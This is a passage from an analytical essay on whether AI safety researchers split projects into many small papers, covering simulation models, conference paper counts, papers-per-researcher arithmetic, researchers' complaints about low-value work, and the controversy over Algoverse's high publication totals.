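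The algebra so far assumes that researchers calculate what benefits them. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed that poor research habits can spread even without such calculation. They simulated 100 laboratories whose researchers never cheat. Each laboratory has a level of effort from 1 to 100, and higher effort means fewer false positives but slower work. One hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories can publish every new positive result but no new negative results.

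At each step one laboratory closes, usually an old one. The most successful of ten laboratories picked at random then founds a new one, which copies the founder's methods with small random changes. Success depends mostly on how much a laboratory has published.

By the formulas, a laboratory at the starting effort of 75 gets a positive result from about one hypothesis in eight, and about 36% of those results are false. A laboratory at the minimum effort gets a positive result from about two hypotheses in three, and 88% of those results are false. It also starts studies more often, so it publishes nearly nine times as much. As a result, effort collapsed over many generations. It fell more slowly, but still fell, when as many as half of all studies were replications. Smaldino and McElreath later corrected a coding error in how laboratories chose replications and reported that their conclusions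 stood.

Laboratories in this simulation can't split a finding into several papers, so the simulation isn't direct evidence about slicing. But the same mechanism could spread slicing if newcomers learn how much belongs in a paper from mentors who got their positions through long publication lists. The effect would be weaker in a field where the people choosing candidates read their work, or where researchers can easily publish negative results.

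*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) used a similar simulation in which sample size evolves. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect, so a rival may publish first. Rewarding whoever published first led the population towards smaller samples. Making each study harder to start helped, because it most affected scientists who ran many poor studies, as the companion post *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains.

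This start-up cost works much like w in the splitting model, but a small increase in w would have little effect. In the illustrative project, each write-up would have to take 12 weeks before splitting stopped being worthwhile. A policy requiring that would be absurd, and it would also stop people writing useful short papers. One of the journal reviewers objected that the main results of Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". The same is true of the splitting model, which is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

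*Publish Big or Publish More*, an unreviewed note by Gu, analyses splitting with the mathematics of selling goods separately or as a bundle. A researcher chooses how high a bar to aim for, and gets a reward equal to the bar if the work clears it and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are two findings, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. Published separately, they bring an expected total of 2. Together they are worth at least 3 three times out of four, so one big paper aiming for 3 brings an expected 2.25. If each finding is instead equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, separate papers bring an expected total of 1 and the bundle at most 0.75. Bundling does better in the first case because a weak finding still adds something to a strong one. Neither example counts writing time, which Gu's framework can include and which would favour bundling a little more.

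### When small papers serve readers better

Splitting can also make research more efficient. A short paper with one claim is easier to read and may be easier to review, as Gu argues. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) accepts that there can be legitimate substantive, methodological or practical reasons for publishing several papers from one project.

Early release is probably the best of these reasons. If the findings in the illustrative project come at even intervals and the researcher writes up each one before starting the next, the papers come out in about weeks 9, 17 and 26. A single paper would present all three results in week 22. Splitting the project therefore releases the first two results sooner and the last one about a month later. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) argues that sharing partial progress saves other researchers from duplicating it, and that rewarding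 parts of a large project can make sharing worthwhile for everyone involved. A ban on credit for partial results would remove that benefit.

Earlier feedback is another reason to split a project. If a reader finds a mistake in the first paper in week 9, the team can avoid building another four months of work on it. However, a forum post or a talk might draw the same criticism with less writing, and neither has to appear on a publication list.

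Researchers also publish early to establish priority, but they may overrate the danger of waiting. Structural biologists put their chance of losing a race to publish at 27%, when the true figure was 3%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. They also expected to lose 59% of a project's citations if they were scooped, about three times the real loss. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that the most promising protein structures attracted more competition, and that scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. The risk of being scooped could be higher in machine learning, where experiments are often quicker to repeat, so these figures don't show that AI safety researchers worry too much.

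A small paper lets newcomers practice the whole process, from choosing a question to answering reviewers. A fellow with 12 weeks can realistically finish one, and three fellows on one project can each lead a paper. This is a good argument for modest first projects but a weaker one for dividing a finished project, since fellows could learn much of the same by leading sections of a joint paper.

Reviewers also limit the gain by rejecting thin work. If they accept only 20% of the thin papers in the example, three papers bring the same 0.6 expected acceptances as one full paper and take four weeks longer. This limit doesn't apply to preprints, and it may be weak at workshops that invite short papers. Splitting also makes more work for reviewers. At three reviews per submission, a project split into three papers needs nine reviews instead of three.

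### How many researchers respond to the incentive

We can't tell from the model how many people split their work because they benefit from it. Some won't think of it, and others will consider it dishonest or worry about their reputation. In interviews with astronomers for *Insights into the effects of indicators*, one faculty member said that salami slicing "rarely happens", while a postdoc said that "it happens all the time". Some interviewees were so afraid of being accused of salami slicing that they hesitated to split results even when separate papers would have communicated them better.

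In *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), a doctoral student and a faculty member admitted to splitting their work into several papers. The faculty member wasn't proud of it but said "there is no sainthood in being a scientist". Another doctoral student had watched colleagues do it and found it "ridiculous". A handful of interviews can show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

Longer publication lists don't prove that researchers are slicing their work either. Biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had an average of 22 publications, up from 12.5 for those hired in 2005, and some researchers have read this rise as evidence of slicing. But larger teams could also explain it, since every co-author can list the same paper. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five fields of science, engineering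 and health. Recent cohorts appeared on more papers than earlier ones, but their output was flat or falling once Leibel divided the credit among co-authors.

This is evidence against the idea that slicing has driven the growth in those fields, but it doesn't rule slicing out. A typical paper may now take more work than it used to, and researchers who put more work into each project could be splitting it into more papers while their adjusted totals stay flat.

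## How many AI safety papers there are, and whether output per researcher has risen

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 34 safety papers accepted at major AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, about 38 times as many. The total would rise if many researchers split their work into several papers, but also if thousands of new researchers each wrote one ordinary paper.

Silva and Oduro counted safety papers as part of a study mainly about how often safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences: four on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI.

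| Year | Accepted papers on all topics | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

### Bigger conferences and a bigger share

The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences grew about 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, as the total number of accepted papers grew 2.9-fold and safety's share of them grew 13-fold. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences would have accepted about 100 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282.

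The number of AI ethics papers at the same conferences rose from 318 to 1,213, while their share of all papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. About two-thirds of the increase in number came from the growth of the conferences.

A separate count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and gives similar results. It counts 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025, when they made up 6.1% of the total. In 2026, ICML and ICLR accepted 999 safety papers, 8.3% of their total, before NeurIPS had met. Overall acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences grew mainly because people submitted more papers.

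Slicing could explain only a small part of a 38-fold rise. If nobody sliced anything in 2020 and every safety project in 2025 was split into three papers, the 1,282 papers from 2025 would represent about 427 projects, still nearly 13 times as many as in 2020. Slicing can't have been nearly that common, so most of the growth must have come from more projects.

Silva and Oduro also left out preprints and workshop papers, so a project that appeared as a preprint, a workshop paper and a full paper counts only once. Their figures therefore don't measure how often researchers split one project into several preprints or workshop papers.

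### How far to trust the count

Silva and Oduro used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and everything else. They told it to keep doubtful cases, and it kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. They then used a later version of the model to sort those papers by whether safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal. Dropping the papers where it was a side note left 2,182.

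To check the labels, they ran a second language model, Gemma 4, on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. In the second stage they agreed 85% of the time, but most papers passed, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only moderate at 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

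One of the two researchers then read each paper on which the models disagreed. They sided with the original model in 12 of 30 cases in the first stage and 29 of 34 in the second. All 18 first-stage errors were papers that the original model should have dropped, so the second stage could still remove them. Neither researcher checked the papers on which the models agreed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

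These errors are much too small to explain the rise. If a fifth of the 2025 papers didn't belong and all of the 2020 papers did, the count would still have risen 30-fold. The exact multiple is sensitive to small errors, though, because the 2020 count was only 34. Six more papers in 2020 would lower the multiple to 32, and six fewer would raise it to 46.

The rules for borderline cases create a bigger uncertainty. Silva and Oduro class research on fooling a narrow image classifier as reliability, but research on fooling a large language model as safety. Researchers who have studied such attacks for ten years therefore enter the safety count when they switch from image classifiers to chatbots, even though their specialty hasn't changed. This has probably happened often. Research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Some of the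 13-fold growth in share therefore likely comes from established researchers moving to a new kind of model.

### The definition changes the total

AI safety research has no agreed definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, explains in *How we define AI safety* that it wrote its own definition because no authoritative one existed. Other researchers have also written their own, and their paper counts differ enormously.

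Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms.

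Silva and Oduro looked up as many of these papers as they could in their own data. The two teams agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics, but on only 27% of those they classed as safety. Silva and Oduro had put another 31% of the safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Much of the disagreement comes from papers on robustness and on explaining model decisions, which Roytburg and Miller count as safety. Technical vocabulary also causes confusion, since "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, can sound like safety research when it isn't.

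In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works. The search produced 2,783 papers, and after reading them they kept 383 that had a clear safety motivation and lessons beyond one application. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which Silva and Oduro would mostly class as reliability. The search ended on 1 November 2023, just before the steepest growth.

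In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative AI research from five companies and six American universities. They found 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. This share, about one in eight, is far higher than at the conferences. But their definition ranges from aligning models to bias and problems in everyday use, and these eleven institutions are not typical.

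The Observatory's definition is broader still, covering ethics, robustness and governance across all scholarly publishing. Its count rose from about 1,800 papers in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022, as DailyAI reported in *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

| Count | Where it looked | Period | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases, plus followed citations | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
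| Strauss and colleagues | Eleven companies and universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, main tracks only | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020 to 2025, with gaps | 2,874 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Scholarly publications generally | 2022 alone | Over 7,000 |

The Observatory's figure for 2022 is more than 55 times what Silva and Oduro found for 2021 and 2022 combined. In the Observatory's newer data, Carnegie Mellon University alone has 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, while Silva and Oduro found 900 worldwide between 2020 and 2024. The Observatory calls its own numbers "fuzzy estimates" in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

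Any of these definitions could be reasonable for some purpose, but it is a mistake to compare an early figure from one count with a late figure from another. Adding up the Observatory's totals for separate universities would also be a mistake, because a paper with authors at both Carnegie Mellon and Stanford would be counted twice.

### Papers per researcher

To find out whether people are getting more papers out of the same work, we need to know how many people wrote them. Let P be the number of different papers in a year and N the number of different authors. Let a be the average number of authors on a paper and L the average number of papers on each author's list for that year. Every name on a paper is also an entry on somebody's list, so P × a = N × L, and therefore

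P/N = L/a

The left side, P/N, is the number of papers per researcher, which is also the average fractional count because each paper carries one unit of credit in total. P/N stays the same if researchers start adding one another's names to their papers, because L and a rise together, but it rises if the same researchers split their projects into more papers.

For example, 100 researchers who write 50 papers a year with four authors each have an average of two papers on their publication lists for the year. If they write the same 50 papers with eight authors each, the average doubles to four, but there is still half a paper per researcher. If they keep to four authors and split every paper in two, the average also doubles to four, but there is now one paper per researcher. Someone who sees only the lists can't tell the two cases apart.

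Research teams have grown. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading AI conferences. At AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, the average paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. This growth alone would make the average researcher's publication list about 80% longer, even if the ratio of total papers to researchers stayed the same. The figures aren't specific to safety, but safety researchers publish at many of the same conferences and have presumably followed the trend.

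In Roytburg and Miller's data, 6,442 papers on safety and ethics had 20,690 different authors, or roughly 0.31 papers per author over the whole period. About 78% of the authors appeared on only one paper. Since each of the others appeared on at least two, the average paper must have had at least 3.9 authors.

These numbers don't suggest that the typical author was publishing a series of split papers at major conferences. But a small group of prolific researchers could still have been splitting their work heavily, and the data exclude preprints and most workshop papers. The data also give only one figure for the entire period, so they can't show whether papers per author rose or fell.

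The same calculation means little for safety alone. Roytburg and Miller also report 9,634 authors who had written only safety papers, and dividing the 2,874 safety papers by that number gives 0.30. However, people who also worked on ethics wrote some of those papers and are not counted among the 9,634.

The mismatch is worse when paper counts are compared with estimates of the field's size. By one estimate, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The same estimator had put the technical figure at about 300 in 2022. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences covered by Silva and Oduro grew at least tenfold over those three years, so output per researcher would seem to have risen at least fivefold.

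That can't be right, because the estimate covers only people at about 70 known organisations, and most authors of safety papers may never have worked at any of them. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) and then returns to another subject adds to the paper count but not to the headcount. Roytburg and Miller found thousands of authors, though under a broader definition, which shows how many such people there could be.

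The headcount is also rough. The estimator looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess for each organisation. For earlier years, they assumed that each organisation had always had its current staff. This overstates the field's past size, so the published growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low. A reader also pointed out that the estimator's figures for past years had gone up between versions, which suggests that the newest figures will also turn out to be too low.

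MATS's totals match papers to researchers better, because its alumni wrote the papers it counts, but they cover only one programme, where output stayed at about one paper for every three alumni. These sources don't establish whether output per researcher has risen across the field. Roytburg and Miller have promised to release their data, as have Silva and Oduro. Someone could then add author names where necessary and calculate each year's P/N in an afternoon.

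Strauss and colleagues used a fractional count that gave each institution its authors' share of a paper, so OpenAI received half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. This reduced the paper count in their sample by about two-fifths. The remaining credit belonged to co-authors elsewhere, so the reduction reflects collaboration between institutions rather than researchers splitting their work into more papers.

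Even a yearly figure for papers per researcher would need careful interpretation. It could rise because researchers have better tools, or because they publish small results they once left unpublished. It could also stay flat while splitting work into several papers becomes more common, as in Leibel's results for other sciences.

### How to look for slicing directly

Slicing only shows up when you compare what different papers report, and none of these counts involves that comparison. Roytburg and Miller took a useful first step by linking papers that share authors, but they did so to measure how separately the safety and ethics communities work. Someone looking for slices could start from the same links and add three kinds of evidence.

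Overlapping text is the easiest evidence to collect. Software can find repeated passages in thousands of papers, and two slices of one project will often share a description of their methods. But honest companion papers do too, and a researcher who rewrites the shared passages will escape notice. Text overlap is therefore better for finding pairs of papers to read than for deciding whether they are slices or honest companions.

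Shared evidence is more informative than similar wording. All three papers split from the hypothetical project on lie-detecting probes would use the same model and prompts, and perhaps the same training runs, even if they were worded differently. A comparison should look for shared data that the team made and ignore public benchmarks, since half the field may use them. Sharing such data still doesn't prove that a paper was split, because a good dataset can support several separate questions.

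Timing is the weakest evidence that papers were split from one project. Split papers tend to appear close together, but so do other machine learning papers, because people post preprints around conference deadlines. A laboratory with 20 researchers may release six unrelated papers in the same week of May.

A convincing study would combine these signals with expert reading. It could start by collecting every safety preprint, workshop paper and main-track paper from 2020 onwards and merging the different versions of each work. Otherwise, a preprint and its conference version would look like the most blatant example of a split paper. The study would then list all pairs of papers that appeared within a year of each other and share a first or senior author.

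The same procedure would produce a comparison group from another part of machine learning, such as computer vision, matched by year, venue and number of authors. Some slicing surely happens there too, so the rate for AI safety would be impossible to interpret on its own. Experts would then read a random sample of pairs from both groups, without knowing the authors' names or the purpose of the study. They would judge whether the two papers in each pair answer separate questions and whether one paper would have served readers as well.

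The amount of reading is manageable. If 10% of pairs in the comparison group and 20% in AI safety are slices, about 200 pairs from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If two experts each spend an hour on every pair, that comes to about 800 hours, or five months' work for one person. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 10% against 15%, would need nearly 700 pairs from each group.

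Software trained on the experts' judgements could then screen the remaining pairs, but its raw count would be too high if slices are rare. Suppose 5% of pairs are slices, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would flag 45 slices and 95 other pairs, so about two-thirds of the flagged pairs would be errors. The researchers would have to use the experts' sample to correct the total, and they should never publish the flagged pairs as a list of confirmed slices.

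This would show whether slicing is more common in AI safety, but not whether funders or fellowships cause it. Safety researchers might split their work more often because they study new models that soon go out of date, so early release is more valuable. To test whether fellowships encourage slicing, researchers could count slices as well as papers when they compare applicants just above and below a fellowship's acceptance line.

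## Researchers' complaints about low-value papers, and the replies

Until somebody does such a study, the evidence about low-value papers in AI safety comes mostly from what researchers say. They complain that there are too many papers to read, that people choose safe problems over ambitious ones, that new papers repeat known results with small changes, and that some work labelled safety is about something else. Hardly anyone complains specifically about splitting one project into several papers. It matters who is speaking, because a professor who reads papers and a grantmaker who reads proposals see different parts of the field.

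### Too many papers to read

Hany Farid, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, says he can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year. Landymore reports in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that Farid told The Guardian an average reader has "no chance" of following the literature, and that he now advises his students not to go into AI research. NeurIPS received fewer than 10,000 papers in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025, and now relies on doctoral students to help review them.

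Farid was talking about AI research as a whole, but safety researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2020, someone reading at his pace could have read all 34 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted at ten conferences. In 2025, the same reader would have finished fewer than 8% of the 1,282. But the number of papers alone doesn't show that they have little value. Most people don't need to read everything, and a field can produce more good papers than one person can follow.

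Publishing many papers is more worrying if nobody has time to check them. *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* (General, 2026) reported complaints from academics that people are producing papers quickly and reviewers are only skimming them. Reviewers are usually unpaid and often must assess several submissions by a strict deadline.

### Safe problems and ambitious ones

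Dan Braun, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a forum post that he wished the typical researcher in the field would choose much more ambitious problems, meaning fundamental ones whose solutions would greatly improve people's ability to control AI. His examples included the theory of deep learning and agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals). He blamed hiring and funding incentives for the lack of ambition. He also thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious research that hadn't worked out, often without much money or recognition.

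Braun's strongest evidence was about pay. He guessed that one funded researcher with an unusual long-term programme could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. He was more cautious about grantmaking, which he said he didn't know well. He thought ambitious proposals were hard to assess because they rarely have short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious track record. He expected the same problem in almost any research field.

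Another participant agreed with him about jobs, because companies push their staff towards whatever is important to them at the moment, but disagreed about funding. Someone who makes grants at Coefficient Giving said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for mathematical research meant to give stronger assurances of safety. That was more than the funder had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. They didn't claim it was enough, and mathematical work is only one kind of ambitious research. The grantmaker has a reason to defend their employer's choices, but was the only person in the discussion who gave a total for grants.

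Others doubted that more ambition would help. One argued that the typical AI safety researcher should not be much more ambitious, because they are probably new to the field and perhaps new to research. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for newcomers. Another participant thought that people who try to be ambitious often do worse research, because they ignore interesting leads when they can't yet see how to develop them into something big.

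The disagreement was about topics and money, not about splitting papers. But needing to publish can discourage researchers from ambitious projects even if nobody splits papers. A fellow who has to show a paper after 12 weeks has good reason to choose a question that is sure to produce one. The resulting paper may be complete and honestly reported, and still be less useful than a harder project with a one-in-five chance of success.

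One participant, who had seen a lot of grantmaking, guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate the most unusual proposals. Those people are busy and have strong opinions about which directions are promising. If that is right, a funder that wants more ambitious work will need more of these evaluators' time. Judging applicants by their publication lists would be easier, but it would favour those who had chosen safer problems.

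### Rediscoveries and small variations

Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability pay too little attention to mainstream academic conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. These researchers know the older methods, so they are well placed to notice when someone repeats them. They may also be annoyed to see others get the credit.

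Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe described the attraction of interpretability research in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, funders can influence which papers people write by making their preferred subjects known, even if they never count papers.

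Braun gave the example of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding recognisable concepts in a neural network's internal activity. He would call a paper incremental if it applied them to a new problem or improved them slightly. Such a paper can still be useful, because someone has to find out where a tool works. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that narrow research also gives quick feedback.

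Someone who hasn't read the earlier literature can repeat an old result even without pressure to publish. The usual remedy is to show the work to outside experts, often by submitting it for peer review. The complaint about rediscovery is therefore partly an argument for more formal papers, at least from people who currently publish only on forums.

A related worry concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. Transformer quotes a paper that compares this research with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into what the animals did. Its authors observe that a small, overlapping group from one close community has written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Each of those papers may report a separate experiment, so the overlap isn't evidence of slicing. But ten papers from people who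 share assumptions are weaker evidence than ten from independent teams, and paper counts don't reflect that difference.

### Work labelled safety that may be something else

The Anthropic Fellows programme prompted a long forum argument about what counts as AI safety. One reader looked at six papers from an early round and said two were not primarily about safety. The reader advised applicants to check that they wouldn't end up on such a project.

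One of the two papers found that reasoning models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason longer. A section on AI alignment reported the same effect in a test related to self-preservation, but most of the paper dealt with ordinary performance. The other paper introduced a way to train language models on tasks where nobody has labelled the right answers. The critic thought this work could do more to improve models' abilities than almost any other research.

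The critic disputed two claims that defenders made about the second paper. The first was that its method made models more truthful, helpful and harmless. The critic said the truthfulness test used questions about common misconceptions, so it mostly measured knowledge. The test of helpfulness and harmlessness used almost entirely innocent requests, such as one to design a sudoku puzzle, so it showed little about harm. The second claim was that the method was a form of scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The critic replied that the method rewards answers that are consistent with each other, and that a system with bad goals can be perfectly consistent.

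One defender was willing to accept that a sixth of the projects had ended up outside safety and that another sixth could help both safety and general capabilities, and thought this a good ratio. They argued that research depends on a few big successes and that projects often don't end up where they were meant to go. This is a reasonable argument for letting fellows follow unexpected results, but it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to work on safety. The critic replied that such an applicant might face an awkward choice about refusing a project.

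The same defender asked whether fellows who had worked for months and found something interesting outside safety should simply not publish, "having nothing to show for their fellowship". Not publishing would also hide any safety results the project produced. The question shows how much pressure fellows can be under to publish. A programme could reduce that pressure by giving them credit for a good internal report or a clear account of why a project failed.

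The argument then turned to motives. The critic had used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capabilities research as safety research, but later said they didn't think the researchers had done it deliberately. Another defender, who knew several of the researchers, was confident they sincerely cared about safety. This defender thought it much simpler to say the researchers might be wrong. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed AI Safety Camp's application to the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that a company with billions of dollars at stake can influence its researchers without anyone consciously intending it. Neither could settle the question, because Habryka had not examined the two papers and the defender could hardly rule out unconscious bias.

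Two papers out of six is also too small a sample to judge the programme today, and Anthropic has since brought in mentors from a wider range of safety research. But the argument does affect the count. Someone counting that round's safety papers would get four, five or six depending on whom they believed, even though nobody disagrees about what the fellows did.

### The case for writing more papers

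Some people think AI safety researchers write too few formal papers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger posted the list in 2023, so these reasons may be less common now.

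Researchers who show their work only to people in their own circle miss criticism from anyone who doesn't share their assumptions. Transformer argues that they also give outsiders less reason to trust the work. Some pressure to publish formally could help. It would give a researcher who has posted a good result on a forum a reason to explain it to reviewers who have never met them and who may know of an earlier paper that reported the same result.

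People who avoid conferences also have good reasons. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science can also be poor. Some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews, a practice ICML has condemned. Forum readers can respond within hours, and their comments are sometimes more detailed than a conference reviewer has time to write.

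Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference begins. He said researchers have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if their reputation depends mostly on how many likes they get. Judging researchers by likes instead of publication counts may discourage them from splitting a project into dull pieces, but it also rewards striking claims over careful ones.

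Readers disputed the article in the comments at Transformer. One said that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that academics wouldn't find interesting. MATS's survey figures for top-tier conference papers suggest that "most" is too strong. Another reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond their original community. This reader also doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison.

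Other commenters were more critical of the field. One, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed that people put too much weight on fast progress within accepted approaches and spend too little time checking their assumptions. In a particularly hostile comment about universities, a commenter accused grant committees of forcing academics to do the most incremental and predictable work possible. Braun's complaint about AI safety is similar, so moving more of the research into universities might not make it more ambitious.

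For newcomers, a finished paper is also practice and a credential. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* tells them to aim for a first strong result, preferably a publication at a top machine-learning conference, and warns that this may take several part-time fellowships in a row. It ranks forum posts and preprints below accepted conference papers, and workshop papers below main-track ones. It also gives more weight to first-author papers.

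The roadmap's author estimated from anecdotes that the median person accepted to a full-time, paid fellowship already has a first-author main-track paper at a top conference, or the equivalent. Applicants who believe the estimate will try to get one even where a programme doesn't require it. But the ranking gives them little reason to split a good project, because one main-track paper should help them more than several forum posts or preprints. People who think they have no chance at the main track are more likely to split their work, since a few workshop papers may look like the best they can do.

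### The Algoverse case

The best-known complaint about the number of papers concerns the company Algoverse. Landymore recounts a December 2025 report in The Guardian that its founder, Kevin Zhu, claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year, 89 of which were to be presented at NeurIPS. Zhu had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley. Algoverse teaches AI research to high-school and college students, many of whom co-author his papers. Students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course, during which the company expects them to submit work to a conference.

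Farid called the papers a "disaster" and said that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He also suspected the teams had relied on AI tools to produce the work. Zhu would not confirm or deny that AI had written any of the papers. He said his teams used ordinary productivity tools and sometimes language models to copy-edit or improve clarity.

Farid could see the publication list but not how the teams worked. Even so, 113 papers in a year leave little more than two working days for each. The subjects range from finding nomadic herders in sub-Saharan Africa to evaluating skin lesions and translating Indonesian dialects, as General notes, and each would normally require specialist knowledge. It is hard to believe that one person contributed substantially to every paper. Some of the papers may still be good, because students and other mentors also worked on them. The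 company lists three principal investigators besides Zhu, including researchers at Meta and OpenAI.

### Sixty papers by 230 students

On 27 October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 "unique papers" by 230 of its students, up from 7 papers the year before. It expected more acceptances, which may explain why Zhu's total was higher by December. Algoverse called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field, but it grouped the papers under what appear to be workshop names.

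The list has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two headings. The company was right to count unique papers rather than entries in its announcement, although the list doesn't account for all 60. About six papers may have been missing when it was posted.

NeurIPS accepted 24.52% of main-track submissions in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Workshops are generally less selective, but a parent or admissions officer who hears that a student has "a paper at NeurIPS" could easily assume it was accepted to the main track.

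Algoverse also advertises that 15 of 22 teams (68%) in one 2024 cohort and 14 of 20 (70%) in another had work accepted. Its website compares these results with acceptance rates of 30–50% for established research institutions. But the share of teams that get something accepted isn't the same as an acceptance rate for papers. A team that tried three venues, with a one-in-three chance at each, would have about a 70% chance of at least one acceptance.

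### Zhu's reply

Zhu defended Algoverse in the comments on the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, which lists the company's AI safety fellowship. A newcomer to the field had called Algoverse "pay-to-play" and asked whether this was normal in AI research. Zhu answered that students pay for the company's main programme, but that the AI safety fellowship is separate, free and funded by philanthropy. The roadmap's author said that all the other programmes on the list were also free.

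The fellowship began in the winter of 2025–26, too late to have produced the papers that The Guardian counted. However, Zhu said that a large fraction of the paid programme's research also relates to AI safety. The October list supports his claim. It includes papers on deception, jailbreaking and models that flatter their users, but also papers on driving in rural areas and answering questions in Tamil and Yoruba.

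Zhu compared tuition to the cost of a master's degree, since it pays for mentoring, advice and computing. He said many of his students have no realistic way into a university laboratory, and that the company offers substantial financial aid. It has helped students from countries including Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. In his experience at Berkeley, the few undergraduate research places went disproportionately to people from wealthy families. These are real benefits if the teaching is good, but a student could get most of them from one careful project without Zhu's name on the paper.

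He also argued that his papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's, that Algoverse doesn't set that standard, and that he would welcome a higher one. He is probably right that reviewers gave his teams no special treatment. But reviewers judge whether a paper is good enough for their venue and can't tell how much each author did, so his reply doesn't address Farid's main objection.

Zhu called Algoverse's papers a "rounding error" in the field's growth in submissions. The 89 papers at NeurIPS would be only about 0.4% of its 21,500 submissions, but they seem to have gone to workshops, which have far fewer papers. At one NeurIPS workshop the newcomer checked, Zhu was listed as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers, or 4.5%. More of the workshop's papers could have come from Algoverse, because it lets its students decide whether to list him.

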